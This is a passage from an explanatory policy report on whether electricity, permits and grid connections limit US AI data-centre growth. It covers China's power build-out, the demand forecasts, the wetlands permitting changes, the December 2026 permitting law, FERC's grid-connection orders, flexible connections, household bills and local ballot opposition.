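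The electron gap is also smaller when measured in energy rather than capacity. China's electricity consumption rose from 9,852 TWh in 2024 to 10,368 TWh in 2025, according to Enerdata and S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). That increase of 516 TWh was about six times the US increase, whereas China added ten times as much capacity as the US (14 times excluding US batteries). Wind and solar made up 47% of Chinese capacity that year but only 22% of output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026).

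Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, argued that reaching Lehane's target would require the US to invest, as China has, in everything from mining to grid equipment. It expected renewables to supply most of the new power, with some gas, because gas turbines were getting scarcer and more expensive. But Lehane did not ask the government to keep its incentives for wind and solar, which made up 83% of the Chinese total he wanted to match.

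Gas has since become more important in developers' plans. Taylor and Reolfi of the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, found in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (2026) that planned gas capacity is now comparable to planned solar and wind capacity after adjusting for capacity factor. They warn that a turbine shortage and uncertainty about data centres' demand could still limit gas development.

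Other analysts doubt that the country needs so much new generation, though they were not responding to Lehane. Gillett blames grid connections rather than a lack of generation, and Ostrovsky estimates that there are 76 GW of spare capacity outside peak hours. A national target also does not account for location, since a solar farm in west Texas does not help a data centre in Virginia.

### How much of it AI would need

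By October 2025 OpenAI had announced sites for nearly 7 of Stargate's 10 GW. It was asking the country to build 100 GW a year, ten times Stargate's total capacity.

Three months earlier, *Build AI in America* (2025), by the rival AI company Anthropic, had estimated that the US AI industry would need at least 50 GW in total by 2028, half of what OpenAI's target would add in a single year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic was estimating the power AI would need, while OpenAI was counting the maximum output of new plants. For example, running 50 GW of data centres continuously on solar would take about 200 GW of panels, plus storage.

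Berkeley Lab's central forecast is that data centres' electricity use will grow by 76 TWh a year up to 2030. Meeting each year's growth would take about 10 GW of new plants running at 90% of capacity, or about 35 GW of solar, plus reserves for outages and peak hours. Data centres could therefore justify between a tenth and a little over a third of the 100 GW. The case for the rest depends on demand from factories and households, and on the need to replace retiring power plants.

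### From more electricity to an AI lead

Lehane wrote that limits on US electricity threatened the country's advantage in AI. China's power plants would give it the lead only if they supplied AI data centres, those data centres had enough good chips, and the extra computing produced better or more widely used AI.

So far, little of China's new electricity has gone to data centres. The IEA estimates that they accounted for around 3% of the growth in Chinese demand from 2022 to 2024. Industry accounted for almost half, and homes and businesses for most of the rest. Chinese data centres used a little over 100 TWh in 2024, compared with 192 TWh in the United States. The IEA thought their share of growth could rise to 6% by 2027, or about 30 TWh of added demand a year, well below the growth Berkeley Lab forecasts for US data centres.

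Chips are the more serious obstacle. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

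Plentiful power can partly make up for inefficient chips. If a Chinese chip needed twice as much electricity for the same work, China could build the extra supply more easily than an American company could, but it would still have to obtain the chips.

This could change if China's chip production catches up. China could then put the new chips to work quickly, while US companies might be waiting for grid connections. New US power plants take years to connect, so the US government would be acting too late if it waited for China to solve its chip shortage. This is a good reason to start building early, but the urgency depends on how fast Chinese chip production grows. Lehane did not discuss the shortage.

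Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

That is a modest amount of electricity by the standards of this debate. If chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, run at 40% of that speed and draw 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, they would use about 100 gigawatt-hours to perform 10^26 operations. The Abilene campus would use that much in three and a half days at full power. Most of the demand for power must therefore come from other work, such as answering users' requests and running research experiments.

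Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test new algorithms, so a country with more electricity and enough chips to use it could also make faster progress on algorithms.

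## What government and companies did about the bottleneck

By December 2026 the federal government had granted much of what the executives wanted on permits but had moved more slowly on grid connections. The biggest change to permitting became law only on 3 December, so it cannot have sped up any data centre now running. Meanwhile, companies looked for ways around the grid connection queue, and voters in dozens of towns turned against data centres.

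### Wetlands permits

President Trump first responded with an executive order on 23 July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. For projects with at least $500 million of committed spending or more than 100 megawatts of new demand, he told agencies to look for exemptions from NEPA review and to offer federal land. He also asked the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a nationwide wetlands permit specifically for data centres.

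The Corps made a much smaller change. From 15 March 2026, it listed data centres among the commercial developments covered by an existing permit, Nationwide Permit 39, though they already qualified, according to the law firm Troutman's *US Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Package* (2026). The permit lets a developer fill up to half an acre of protected water or wetland, according to ALL4's *United States Army Corps of Engineers to Reissue Expiring Nationwide Permits*. Projects that would fill more still need an individual permit, which is probably the source of the 18-to-24-month waits that Brad Smith described.

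A Supreme Court ruling did far more to spare developers that wait. *Sackett v. EPA* (2023) limited the Clean Water Act's coverage of wetlands to those with a continuous surface connection to relatively permanent waters, so developers can fill many others without federal permission. *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026) reported POLITICO's analysis of 95 Corps documents from January 2024 to June 2026, which found at least 26 data centres with streamlined permits and dozens more with no wetlands permit. In Milam County, Texas, the developers of a 600-plus-acre Stargate site withdrew their application after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told its staff to apply the ruling more strictly.

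The delay Smith described has therefore disappeared at many sites, but this does not show that the Corps works faster, because POLITICO counted permits and did not measure how long each one takes. Some data centres still go through a public process. In April 2026 the Corps was inviting comments on a Google proposal, according to Federal News Network's *Army Corps reviews Google data center proposal, seeks public input* (2026). A month later, lobbyists for AI data centres asked the Corps to expand its streamlined permits, as Willson reported in *Energy, AI groups call for expanding streamlined water permits* (2026), which suggests that the existing limits still get in their way.

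The ruling was also two years old when Smith testified, so many developers could already avoid the permit he complained about. An EPA proposal may soon let more of them avoid it and could cut months from projects near wetlands, though state rules would still apply, according to Bisnow's *EPA Rule Change Speeds Up Wetland Projects* (2026). Changing the rules can also cause confusion. A shift in wetlands policy sped up a $6 billion data centre project in Arkansas, but it remained unclear whether federal law protects the streams and wetlands that feed a creek beside the site, as Cline reported in *Inside the federal push for a $6 billion data center* (2026).

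### The new permitting law

The SPEED Act, which OpenAI had supported, would have reduced the number of federal actions that require a NEPA review. It passed the House by 221 votes to 196 in December 2025, as CIO Dive reported, but a different bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, became law. Four senators, two from each party, negotiated it. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 on 19 November 2026 and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Trump signed it two days later.

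According to *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026), the act limits how long lawsuits can last, as well as the scope and length of reviews under NEPA and the Clean Water Act. It also makes permits harder to revoke and gives the federal government more authority over some interstate transmission lines. Lehane had asked for several of these changes in his October 2025 letter.

House Democratic leaders objected that the act "guts" NEPA and eliminates judicial review, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). Forty-six Democrats still voted for it. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who co-wrote the act, hopes it will lead to more renewable energy, which Trump has been reluctant to support, according to Portuondo's *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (2026). The administration expects $1.5 trillion of new energy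 investment.

The law will probably help power lines, pipelines and power plants more than data centres, because few data centres on private land need a NEPA review. In October 2026, however, an appeals board upheld a requirement for a separate environmental review of what would have been the first commercial data centre on US public land, according to News From The States' *Data center project proposed on federal land gets sent back* (2026). Developers who took up Trump's offer of federal sites could therefore face a review they would avoid on private land.

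### Grid connections

On 23 October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to speed up grid connections for large electricity users. He wanted standard rules for loads above 20 megawatts and a final decision by 30 April 2026. The directive was legally delicate because states and utilities have traditionally handled customers' connections.

FERC acted on 18 June 2026, seven weeks late. It gave the six regional grid operators it oversees 60 days to justify their existing rules or propose better ones, rather than writing national rules itself. It wanted the operators to address faster studies, fair sharing of costs, generation beside data centres and new services for flexible loads. The orders did not themselves change any operator's rules, according to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Analysts told Bloomberg Law that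 this caution protected FERC, for the time being, from lawsuits over its authority (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026).

PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, wanted to curtail large loads that lacked matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, finding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

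The operators filed their proposals on 16 November, about three months after the original deadline. PJM proposed to study data centres and power plants together in a one-year review, as Howland reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). That would be much shorter than waits of several years, but it would only identify the necessary upgrades sooner, and someone would still have to build them.

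#### Connecting early in return for curtailment

Normally a data centre waits to connect until the grid can supply its full load in the worst hour of the year. With a curtailable connection, it can connect once the grid can supply that load in nearly every hour. When the grid operator warns of a shortage, the data centre can pause training runs, move work to another region, or use batteries and generators. After the grid upgrades are finished, it may be able to switch to an ordinary connection.

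The estimate of 76 GW of spare capacity that Ostrovsky cited comes from *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University. They took hourly demand for 22 grid areas, which cover 95% of US peak demand, and added a constant new load to each. They then calculated how much load would fit below each area's existing seasonal peaks if the new users cut back whenever necessary:

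| Yearly consumption given up | New load that fits |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

At 0.25%, the new users would cut back during about 85 hours a year, for 1.7 hours at a time on average. They would rarely have to shut down completely. The total loss would equal 22 hours at full power.

Berkeley Lab's central forecast is that data centres will need roughly 104 GW more connection capacity in 2030 than in 2024, so 76 GW of spare capacity would cover almost three-quarters of the increase. That share is optimistic, because Norris and colleagues left out limits on transmission lines, and the spare capacity is spread across the country while data centres cluster in a few places. Growing demand from other users would also take up some of the spare capacity.

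In *Flexible Data Centers* (2025), the software company Camus Energy and its research partners modelled 500-megawatt data centres at six sites in PJM. They found that data centres that used flexible connections and paid for new capacity could come online three to five years sooner, and that the grid could supply them in more than 99% of hours.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can cut their power use on request. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, the start-up Emerald AI reduced the power draw of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours while keeping its work within agreed performance limits. The cluster was tiny compared with a 1 GW campus, and operators may be less willing to slow down work for paying customers.

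Even so, flexibility costs far less than leaving equipment idle. At Stargate's announced cost, equipment and buildings for 1 GW cost about $10 billion a year. Giving up 0.25% of the computing would waste about $25 million of that, while leaving the equipment idle for a year would waste all of it.

### On-site power, reactors and batteries

The Abilene campus shows how quickly a company can build when it combines grid power with its own generation. The developer, Crusoe, started construction in June 2024, and OpenAI was running early workloads in the first buildings by September 2025. Crusoe also planned about 360 megawatts of gas turbines on the site, less than a third of the campus's planned peak demand, so Abilene would still depend mainly on the grid.

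GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, had orders and reservations for 83 GW at the end of 2025, about four years of work at the 20 GW a year it planned to reach. On-site power still requires permits. The turbines need air-quality approvals, and a new pipeline to supply them could need approval from FERC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*.

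The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put average waits in 2025 at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. Labour shortages also affect schedules. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Oracle had postponed some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of workers and materials, though Oracle denied any delay to its contractual commitments.

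Restarting closed nuclear reactors avoids much of the construction that a new plant requires, but there are few to restart. Besides Microsoft's deal for Three Mile Island, Google agreed in October 2025 to buy most of the output of Duane Arnold, a 615-megawatt reactor in Iowa that its owner hoped to restart in early 2029. Holtec is restarting the 800-megawatt Palisades plant in Michigan. Together the three plants would provide about 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 17 gigawatts of connection capacity that data centres may add every year.

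Batteries suit short curtailments, though they can't replace a power plant. In 2025 the developer Aligned Data Centers agreed to pay for a 31-megawatt battery beside a campus in the Pacific Northwest so that the campus could connect before the utility finished its upgrades. The battery can run for two hours at full power, which is slightly longer than the average cut in the Duke study but too short to cover a heatwave that strained the grid all afternoon.

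### Household bills

More demand can lower or raise electricity bills. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) found that states where demand grew faster from 2019 to 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. More sales spread a grid's large fixed costs over more units of electricity.

That benefit depends on spare capacity, and PJM has been running out of it. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in future peak hours. Its independent market monitor attributed about half the cost of three recent auctions, $23.1 billion, to data centres. Spread over three years, that is around $115 a year for each of the 67 million people in the region, although businesses pay part of it. Some of the cost comes from forecast demand, so customers are paying for data centres that may never open.

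Both findings can be true, because the first averages over years when many states had spare power. The PJM figures are the better guide for data centres opening now in crowded regions.

Companies have promised to protect households from the cost of powering data centres. Microsoft pledged in January 2026 to ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centres, and OpenAI made a similar promise for Stargate the same month. In March, seven companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise to pay for the generation and grid upgrades they need. Geman reports that the new permitting law also includes provisions to make data centres pay for grid upgrades.

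These promises cover direct costs better than they cover the effect on market prices. Microsoft's earlier written answer to Senator Fetterman had the same gap.

### Local refusal

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict construction in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

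Measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so these towns are not a random sample. Developers can also build elsewhere, but the best sites are close to high-capacity power lines, and losing one can put a company at the back of another utility's queue.

Faster federal permits do not override a local refusal, because cities and counties control zoning. The new law increases federal authority over some transmission lines, but this does not help a company that can't get permission for the building those lines would serve.

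Lighter federal review could make local opposition worse. Near Canton, Ohio, the Corps approved an Amazon-backed data centre in August 2025 without public comment. One resident told Willson that construction equipment was already on the site when she heard about the project the following winter. An individual wetlands permit would have required a public notice. Without that notice, residents may not learn of a project until it is too late to change its design, which leaves a zoning fight or a ballot measure as their main way to object. It is unclear whether this has increased opposition, since most complaints are about bills and water supplies, which a wetlands review would not settle.

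### What executives said later about power and chips

The clearest support for the executives' case came in late 2025 from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. He said on the BG2 podcast that his problem was not the supply of chips but a shortage of "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power, and that he could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". His remark is good evidence that chips were not Microsoft's binding constraint at the time, but weak evidence about permits, because a slow utility, a late transformer or a lack of builders could also have caused the shortage.

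On the same podcast, Altman warned that companies with long-term energy contracts could lose a lot of money if a very cheap source of energy arrived at scale. This is compatible with his earlier Senate testimony that no long-term investment mattered more than energy, but it helps explain why companies might hesitate to finance power plants that take decades to pay off.

CoreWeave's Michael Intrator had told the Senate that he expected no construction delays. But in November 2025 CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year because an outside developer was behind schedule, and Intrator told investors that the shortage was more of powered buildings than of electricity. The Wall Street Journal later reported that rain and wind had delayed work by about 60 days at a site in Denton, Texas, intended for OpenAI. Faster permits and more power plants would not have prevented that delay.

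Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the industry's bottleneck was perhaps power but might at some point become chips. Asked in February 2026 what worried him most, Google's Sundar Pichai named computing capacity and listed power, land and supply chains among the constraints.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, put more weight on the comparison with China. In December 2025 he said that an AI data centre in the United States takes about three years from breaking ground to completion. Epoch AI's figure for the largest sites is under two years. Huang also said that China has about twice as much energy as the United States, though he thought Nvidia's chips were generations ahead of China's. Nvidia gains if customers can power more of its chips.

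AMD's Lisa Su continued to emphasise computing, predicting at the CES trade show in January 2026 that the world would need about a hundred times as much AI computing within five years. Electricity supply could not grow nearly that fast, so most of the increase would have to come from more efficient chips.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Elon Musk predicted that chip makers would soon be producing more chips than companies could turn on, perhaps by the end of 2026. The IEA's forecast that high-bandwidth memory will stay scarce until at least the end of 2027 suggests otherwise. Nadella, also at Davos, said AI companies would lose the public's permission to use scarce energy unless AI visibly improved things such as health and education.
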